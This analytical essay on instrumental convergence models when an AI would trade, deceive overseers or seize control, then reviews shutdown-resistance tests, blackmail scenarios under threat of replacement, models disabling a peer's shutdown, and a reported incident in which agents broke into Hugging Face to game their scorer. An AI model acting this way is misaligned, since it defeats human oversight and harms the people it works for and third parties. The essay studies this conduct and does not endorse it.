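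However, Yudkowsky's example is a superintelligence that nobody initially opposes. Suppose the meadow's inhabitants will defend themselves, and an attempt to seize it succeeds with probability p. The agent scores 4 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, since it then loses everything. Without trade, an agent that is indifferent to the meadow can score 2 peacefully, so it should attack if p is above 1/2. If the inhabitants sell it two units of energy, it can score 3 without fighting, so it should attack only if p is above 3/4. Trade makes an attack less attractive, but it doesn't protect the inhabitants from an agent that is nearly certain to win.

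Benson-Tilsen and Soares reach much the same conclusion. Their model predicts that agents will trade as long as trade yields more than taking resources by force or other means. They accept Waser's argument for cases where trade is the easiest way to get resources from people, but they think it is reasonable to assume trade is easiest only if the machine isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how powerful a rational agent would be compared with everyone else, and less about what it would do.

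When agents are about equally strong, the damage from fighting gives both a reason to avoid it. Suppose two agents are competing for ten units of resources, and a fight would destroy two units and give the winner the other eight. If each is equally likely to win, each can expect four units from fighting, so both do better with an even split, which gives them five each.

Peace can still be better for both when one side is stronger, but the weaker side gets worse terms. If one agent would win nine times out of ten, it can expect 7.2 units from fighting and the other only 0.8. Both would do better if the stronger took 8.5 and the weaker 1.5. So even if a powerful AI always preferred a deal to a fight, people might end up with very little.

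A deal also has to last. If the two sides are equally strong today but the machine will be able to win nine times out of ten next year, it will have little reason to keep to an even split then. If people see this coming, they may prefer to fight now, when they can expect four units, rather than wait until they might have to accept one or two. The machine, by contrast, has an incentive to cooperate until it no longer needs to, so its good behaviour this year would be weak evidence of what it would do next year.

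Laws can make agreements last if an agent that breaks one loses its trade with everyone else, or if the others jointly punish it. This favours cooperation in a world of many comparably strong agents, even if one of them could defeat any other individually. But these laws protect people only if those who enforce them are willing to do so on people's behalf, because a group of powerful machines could respect each other's property and still take ours.

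Influence over people can also be useful even without conflict. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* lists convincing other agents to do what an AI wants as a subgoal that would help with many different final goals. An agent that needs people's work has some reason to keep them productive, though not necessarily to leave them in charge.

### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

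Turner and colleagues wrote that agents of the kind they study would generally stop us from deactivating them if they physically could. Thorstad argues that this doesn't support the claim that agents would pursue something that would disempower humanity. Resistance to shutdown would explain why we couldn't simply turn off an agent that was already doing so, but not why it had started. He accepts that the two would be connected if agents thought they had to disempower humanity to prevent shutdown, but says that this needs a separate argument.

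Gallow noted that an agent might face fewer decisions in a world without people, which makes the connection harder to establish. Thorstad also reports Gallow's point that a bias toward keeping options open isn't a bias toward making them as secure as possible, so an agent might keep its options open without removing every threat to them.

These points count more strongly against killing people than against disempowering them. In the maze, when A traps H in the corridor, H still exists and A can still interact with it. An agent that valued people as workers or trading partners could keep them while preventing them from interfering.

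Defenders of the catastrophic claim can reply that overseers who can switch an agent off are themselves an obstacle to its goal. Disabling one switch doesn't help for long if the people who installed it can cut the power or install another, so to be secure, the agent has to take away their ability to stop it.

The strength of this incentive depends on how likely the overseers are to intervene and how long the agent's work will take. Suppose the agent cares only about finishing a project. It will certainly finish if it succeeds in taking control from its overseers, but a failed attempt ends the project. The table shows its chance of finishing if it leaves them in control.

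| Chance of shutdown each month | Project takes 20 months | Project takes 200 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98% | 82% |
| 1% | 82% | 13% |
| 5% | 36% | Less than 0.01% |

Each figure is also the chance of success that an attempt to take control must exceed to be worthwhile. With a short project and tolerant overseers, the agent should try only if it is more than 98% likely to succeed. With a long project and overseers who often shut systems down, even an attempt that would probably fail is better than leaving them in control. So the reply is right that overseers can be an obstacle, but removing them isn't always the agent's best option.

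The agent's behavior can also affect the risk of shutdown. If its overseers would be happy for it to finish the project, it can make shutdown less likely by doing the work well and keeping them informed. If they would stop the project as soon as they understood it, openness would make shutdown more likely, and the agent would have a reason to deceive them or take away their control.

An agent trying to avoid shutdown might not need to take control from anyone else. If only one company wanted to stop the agent, copying itself to computers the company couldn't reach might be enough to protect it, and humanity as a whole would lose little of its power. But if governments would search for the copies and could shut down any data centre that held them, the agent would have to stop the governments to be secure. Whether avoiding shutdown requires disempowering humanity therefore depends on how many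 people would try to stop the agent, and on whether it could escape them without defeating them.

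## What tests and incidents with language-model agents show

Instrumental convergence predicts that a language model will sometimes avoid shutdown because it has to keep running to reach its goal. But a model may avoid shutdown for other reasons, so counting how often it does so isn't enough to test the prediction. We also need to know what makes the model stop avoiding shutdown.

### What would count as evidence

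If a behaviour is a convergent means, it should appear under many unrelated goals. A model that resists shutdown only while solving maths problems may have learned something specific to those problems. The behaviour should also stop when it no longer serves the goal. An agent that resists shutdown so that it can finish a job loses that reason once the job is done or a successor is ready to do it better.

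Capability should also affect this behaviour, but more capable models need not resist more often. In the two-door example, better planning made an agent more likely to take the right door when most goals favoured it, and less likely when they didn't. Greater capability should therefore widen the gap between how often models use a means when it helps and how often they use it when it doesn't.

The same behaviour could also come from ambiguous instructions, imitation of stories about AI, habits that training rewarded, or awareness of being in a test. Each explanation implies that a different change would remove the behaviour.

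| Explanation | The behaviour should disappear when |
|---|---|
| The model needs it to reach its goal | The goal is complete, or somebody else will complete it |
| The instructions are ambiguous | The user says which instruction takes priority |
| The model imitates stories about AI | The situation no longer resembles such a story |
| Training rewarded a habit | Developers change the training |
| The model suspects a test | The model believes that the situation is real |

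Several of these explanations can be true at once. Suppose a user asks a model to finish a task and also to accept shutdown, without saying which matters more. Ambiguity may explain why the model puts the task first, while instrumental convergence explains why that priority leads it to sabotage the shutdown. Telling the model that shutdown takes priority removes the ambiguity but also changes the goal, so if the model then complies, the result is consistent with both explanations.

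### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Palisade Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, ran the best-known shutdown experiments. As Thorstad reports, Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen leading models a list of maths problems, which the models had to fetch one at a time by running a command. Partway through, the models received a warning that running the command again would trigger a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting shutdown if it still answered later problems.

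The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when the prompt added that models should comply even if this interfered with the task, and 2% when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority over all others.

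By contrast, Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reports that stricter prompting raised Grok 4's resistance to shutdown from 93% to 97%. Palisade varied both the wording of the instruction and where it appeared, so the two accounts may describe different versions of the test. Palisade's researchers considered survival behaviour and ambiguous instructions as explanations, but thought these couldn't fully explain the resistance.

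Thorstad isn't surprised that models resisted shutdown when they weren't told to comply, since they had a task to finish and no reason to think shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He attributes the problem largely to Grok 4, and suggests that most results for the other twelve models might count against widespread resistance. That seems fair for the prompts that told models to comply, but without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. His other objections are harder to answer. The experiment used a single task, so it can't show that resistance appears under many goals, and the models would have done no harm by staying on.

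In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind describe a similar test, built to find out why models resist shutdown. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times on each version. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to run the command that would shut it down, so a model that first tried to save its answers counted as noncompliant.

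| Version of the test | Compliance |
|---|---|
| The shutdown notice comes without warning | 7% |
| The user warns the model in advance and tells it to allow shutdown | 84% |
| The user says that shutdown takes priority over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| As above, but the shutdown will also wipe the model, and a newer one will replace it | 100% |
| The instructions are the original ones, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

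OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in 500 runs of each of the last three versions. If a model complies in all of 1,000 runs, its true rate of resistance is very probably below about 0.3%, though it could be higher in a slightly different test. Small differences in wording matter a good deal, since Palisade's own clarified prompts worked less well in the DeepMind researchers' environment than the prompts those researchers wrote.

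The last row is the most relevant to the second criterion. The models stopped resisting when the shutdown came after they had submitted their answers, at which point staying on would have gained them nothing. Rajamanoharan and Nanda treat this as evidence against an innate survival drive. It is good evidence that the models didn't strongly value staying on for its own sake, but instrumental convergence predicts the same result. Moving the shutdown to the end also removed the conflict between instructions, so the experiment can't show whether the earlier resistance was instrumental or due to ambiguity.

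Reasoning that the shutdown notice might be a test also contributed to non-compliance. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified the model's written reasoning, and people checked a sample of the results. Without the warning, 93% of runs were non-compliant, and in 33% of those the reasoning included doubt about whether the notice was part of the real challenge. With the warning, only 16% of runs were non-compliant, but 89% of those included this doubt.

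Combining these figures shows that the warning nearly eliminated non-compliant runs in which the model expressed no suspicion that the shutdown was part of the puzzle, from about 62% of all runs to just under 2%. Non-compliant runs in which it did express that suspicion fell only from about 31% to 14%. In a discussion of the results, one of the researchers compares the test to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. A player might reasonably assume that the real puzzle is how to take the key without ending the game.

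The same discussion contains a disagreement about what the experiment tested. One of the researchers distinguishes narrow from general instrumental convergence. In the narrow kind, the model resists shutdown because shutdown would prevent it from finishing its task. In the general kind, training has led the model to preserve itself in any situation. The researcher thinks the narrow kind and ordinary instruction-following explain all the results.

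The theory of instrumental convergence has always been about the narrow kind of resistance to shutdown, in which staying on helps with the current task. It doesn't require an agent to carry one goal from one session to the next. A model could work out afresh in every session that staying on is useful, and so resist shutdown across many tasks without any lasting goal of surviving.

But the distinction affects how easily people can prevent the behaviour. If a model takes its goal from the prompt, its user can add a rule that shutdown comes first. The critic expects such rules to work only for the behaviour they name, so a model that accepts shutdown might still report its user to the government. The researcher agrees that a general instruction to obey the user's intent would probably not have worked in this test, because the model was unsure what the user intended. BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance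 revisited*, a one-week replication, leaves open whether resistance would return if the task seemed more urgent or the shutdown looked like a system fault.

### Threats of replacement

Anthropic's experiments gave models a way to harm someone. In one, Claude Opus 4 could read a fictional company's emails, which implied that an engineer was about to replace the model with a new system and was having an affair. Willison's *Agentic Misalignment* quotes Anthropic's safety report on the model, which states that Claude often tried to blackmail the engineer in these scenarios.

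Anthropic then tested sixteen models from several developers. According to Conffab's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a repost of Anthropic's summary, each model worked for a fictional company, had a harmless business goal and could send emails without approval. The researchers varied whether the company's plans conflicted with that goal and whether the model faced replacement. Problems appeared when either or both of these conditions were present, but not when neither was.

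*Agentic misalignment* (2025) likewise reports that models behaved ethically once the researchers removed the threats and conflicts, so the opportunity to harm the company wasn't enough to make them do it. The harms included blackmail, corporate espionage and, in an extreme scenario, letting a fictional executive die. These results are better evidence than the maths tests that models can turn to harmful means when something obstructs their goal, although the scenarios left them few other options.

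One version of the blackmail scenario tests the instrumental explanation more directly. The model had no explicit goal, and the emails stated that its replacement had exactly the same aims and would perform better. Most models still resorted to blackmail, according to Anthropic's account, which is quoted in a reader's comment on *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*.

An agent that cares only about getting its work done should welcome such a successor, as in the earlier example of a machine whose operators want to replace it with a faster one. It might still resist if it doubts that the successor shares its goal, and some models did argue that they couldn't verify this. Suppose the successor would do twice as much useful work if it shares the goal and none if it doesn't. The agent should then accept replacement if it thinks the goals are more likely than not to match, even if resisting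 carries no risk.

The models' other reasons are harder to fit into this calculation. Sometimes they seemed to barely consider the replacement and argued mainly that they had been good for the company, so shutting them down must be bad. Some simply asserted that self-preservation was critical, or cited ethical rules that nobody had given them. Anthropic suspects that the behavior came from a mixture of an inherent desire for self-preservation, faulty reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up.

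This version therefore counts against a purely instrumental explanation, and imitation fits it better. An office affair, an imminent shutdown and an incriminating email are a familiar plot, and a model that learned from fiction may continue it as a novelist would. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's statement that the harmful behaviour came from deliberate strategic reasoning, not confusion, but the invented rules suggest that confusion played some part. The same passage reports that in 2025 Anthropic knew of no such case outside tests.

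*AI self preservation is probably due to instruction* extends the DeepMind explanation, that the instructions were unclear, to the blackmail. But it notes that the blackmail continued when Anthropic added explicit safety warnings to the prompts. Unclear instructions therefore explain the blackmail less well than they explain the maths tests, unless the warnings still left it unclear what should come first.

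Prompt language that stresses the goal seems to make scheming much more likely. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind study in which attempts to scheme or sabotage for self-preservation dropped to almost nothing without such language. The team also found that prompts used by real businesses almost never contain it, so the study gives little evidence of such attempts in ordinary business use. It also doesn't show whether the language gives a model a stronger goal to protect or suggests that the user would approve of extreme measures.

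Researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz saw models interfere with the shutdown of other models, even though their prompts didn't stress any goal. According to Fortune, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a peer with which it had a good working history in 99.7% of trials. Saving a useful peer can help a model achieve its own goal. But if the peer had nothing to contribute, saving it didn't help the model with its task, and imitation of human loyalty is a more natural explanation. We therefore can't assume that a model that disables an off switch is protecting its goal.

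### Model size and the wording of prompts

InstrumentalEval tests a wider range of situations, using 76 written scenarios designed to tempt models into behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, evading monitoring, copying themselves or gaining extra privileges. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) ran it on versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

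Each scenario ended with one of two short additions. The first encouraged the model to complete its objective without interruption and to preserve its ability to act. The second told it to be transparent, to accept being overridden, and not to deceive anyone or resist shutdown. Another model, GPT-5.2, classified each response by whether it proposed or endorsed instrumental behaviour. In the table, "Base" models were trained only to predict text, "Instruct" models were also trained to follow instructions, and "Thinking" models were trained to reason at greater length.

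| Model | Addition that encourages the behaviour | Addition that forbids it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, Base | 65.9% | 23.5% |
| 30 billion, Base | 60.0% | 25.4% |
| 4 billion, Instruct | 71.8% | 4.2% |
| 30 billion, Instruct | 81.7% | 2.8% |
| 4 billion, Thinking | 81.7% | 9.9% |
| 30 billion, Thinking | 73.2% | 4.2% |

The first column shows that a sentence or two can greatly change a model's answers. It can't show that the models found convergent means for themselves, because the prompt recommended those means. Hoscilowicz gives no figures for the scenarios without either addition, so we can't tell what the models would have proposed by default. The test measures only what a model writes in response to a story, and a model might behave differently if it could act.

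The base models provide some evidence for imitation. Even without training in following instructions, they produced instrumental behaviour in about a quarter of their usable answers when the prompt forbade it. Predicting how such a text would continue is apparently enough to produce the behaviour in writing.

The effect of size is small and inconsistent. Under the second addition, the larger Instruct and Thinking models did better than the smaller ones, but the percentages are consistent with only 71 responses per cell, so the difference between 4.2% and 2.8% would be a single response. Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into differences of a few points. The gap between the two columns grew with size for the Instruct models and shrank for the Thinking models. About a fifth of the larger models' answers under the second addition were outright refusals, which give little evidence of how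 the models would have pursued the task.

Palisade's tests seem to show a clearer effect of capability, because the three most capable models resisted most. But these models also came from different companies and differed in their training. Ranking models by how often they resist can't meet the third criterion, which requires evidence that more capable models resist more when resisting helps with the task and give up more readily when it doesn't.

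### Survival without an assigned goal

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed models in a simulated world and gave them no goal. The agents live on a 30-by-30 grid, use energy at every step, and die when it runs out. They can collect energy, share it, reproduce, or kill other agents and take their energy. The prompt describes these rules but doesn't tell the agents to stay alive.

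In the harshest test, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy and nothing to collect. The researchers repeated the test with one extra sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told an agent to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of poison.

| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Went for the treasure despite the poison |
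|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 83% |

The percentages and standard deviations are consistent with six trials in each cell, so GPT-4o's fall from 83% to 17% is a drop from five attacks in six trials to one in six. If the extra sentence had no effect, a gap at least that wide would still arise by chance about 8% of the time.

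Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but their figures don't show this clearly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Gemini 2.5 Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in five of six trials. When energy was plentiful, GPT-4.1-mini stopped exploring once it had enough energy and could no longer reproduce, while GPT-4o kept exploring.

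The attacks can't show that models treat survival as a means, because the agents had no assigned goal that survival could serve. A prompt that describes death and lists killing as a source of energy also comes close to suggesting an aim. The researchers think the models absorbed survival reasoning from human writing, a form of the imitation explanation. They take GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" as a sign that its other attacks reflected a real survival instinct. But calling the scenario a game didn't change what the agent stood to gain. The model may simply have continued a different kind of story, or treated death in a game as unimportant.

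The treasure test addresses the question more directly, and for some models the result goes against the instrumental explanation. When the path was safe, every model except GPT-4o-mini went for the treasure every time. When they had to cross the poison, four models did so in only a third of trials. An agent that wanted only the treasure would have crossed if it had any chance of getting there before it died. For these models, caution about dying seems to have interfered with the task. But their prompt warned that they would die "soon" after stepping on the poison, so they may have thought they would never reach the treasure.

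GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the researchers describe as larger models, crossed every time. If this pattern held in a bigger experiment, it would fit the third criterion, because the more capable models gave up survival when the task required it.

### Why agents sought access in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents exceeded the limits of a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and reasoning. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Most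 were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular weakness. The evaluation's designers estimate that this is impossible for roughly 30% to 40% of the targets. Many agents decided their task was impossible and looked for another way to pass. They could already work out the answer they had to submit, but they believed an automated scorer would check how they had obtained it. They hoped to find information about this scorer in Hugging Face's systems.

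METR had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Wider access to shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploration in case something useful turned up | 44 |
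| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Since 97 of the 100 agents wanted to know about the scorer, at least 63 of the 66 that sought wider access also had this reason. For nearly all of them, access to the company's systems therefore looks like a means to a passing score. Many of the agents no longer believed they could complete the assigned task in the way the instructions required.

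METR didn't have time to check the classifications behind these figures in detail. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the analysis, was also one of the models that took part in the attack. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but couldn't rule them out.

The way agents treated their own survival fits the instrumental explanation in several cases. One agent abandoned an experiment minutes before submitting its work because it judged that the risk to its score outweighed the benefit. Others ran experiments that were likely to end their runs, often after deciding that they had already ruined their chances of passing. One had plenty of time left but reasoned that its prospects might already be close to zero. An agent that valued survival for its own sake would have had reason to refuse such experiments.

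But many agents also shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and METR saw no sign that they tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. An agent that cared only about its own score would have had little reason to share such discoveries. One researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, so the agents may have shared out of a habit that training rewarded. They may also have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

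A rewarded habit could also explain some of the search for access. Agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something interesting. We could see this as seeking option power, which can be useful before an agent knows what it will do with it. It could equally be a habit of trying everything when a task seems impossible. METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour.

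Ambiguous instructions are a much weaker explanation here than in the shutdown tests. The instructions told agents to use only the specified weakness, and agents often acknowledged that they were going beyond what the user had authorised. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the task. The agents knew they were in an evaluation, which is why they cared about the scorer. But they also recognised that Hugging Face lay outside the evaluation, so we can't dismiss the attack as a harmless part of the test.

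The effort also depended on the agents misunderstanding how they were scored. They sought access because they believed it would help, but they could have passed by submitting what they already had, because OpenAI's version of the evaluation didn't check how agents had obtained their answers. An agent with the same goal and a correct understanding of the scorer would have had much less reason to attack anyone.

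Ethical concerns sometimes changed which methods agents used, but rarely stopped the agents. One agent refused to join what it called malicious activity. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it considered this social engineering, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. The attack continued by other methods. As Carlsmith and Yudkowsky point out, an objection to one method does little good if the agent has others.

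The incident gives little support to the catastrophic claim. When agents tried to alter the records of their actions, they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they intended to hide from people. It also found no attempt to warn anyone. A few agents considered it, but some decided it wasn't their task and others saw no easy way. These agents did serious harm in pursuit of a narrow aim, and nothing in METR's account suggests they sought lasting control over people.

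### Which strategies have appeared

Three of Bostrom's five strategies (survival, resources and better technology) have appeared in these studies and incidents, though not always for the reason his thesis gives.

| Strategy | Setting | Explanations that remain plausible |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Shutdown during maths problems | A means to the task, ambiguous instructions, suspicion of a test |
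| Survival | Blackmail when facing replacement | Imitation, distrust of the successor, suspicion of a test |
| Survival | Attacks over energy in a simulation | Imitation, or an aim that the prompt seemed to suggest |
| Resources | Access and credentials in the Hugging Face incident | A means to a passing score, rewarded habits |
| Better technology | Tools that agents built and shared during the same incident | A means to a passing score, a rewarded habit of collaboration |

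None of these experiments directly tested whether a model would protect its goal from retraining or try to improve its own abilities. InstrumentalEval includes some related scenarios, but its results show what models write when a prompt encourages or forbids such behaviour.

The evidence that agents seek resources as a means to their goals is now stronger than the evidence that they seek survival. In the Hugging Face incident, agents took real actions against clear instructions, and nearly all of them connected those actions to the score they were trying to get. The shutdown experiments have better controls, but changes in wording can eliminate the behaviour completely.

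The first criterion remains the hardest to meet. The maths tests used one kind of task, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face all had the goal of passing the same evaluation. Those agents did converge on common means despite slightly different targets, but their goals were much more alike than those of a paperclip maker and a machine that proves theorems.
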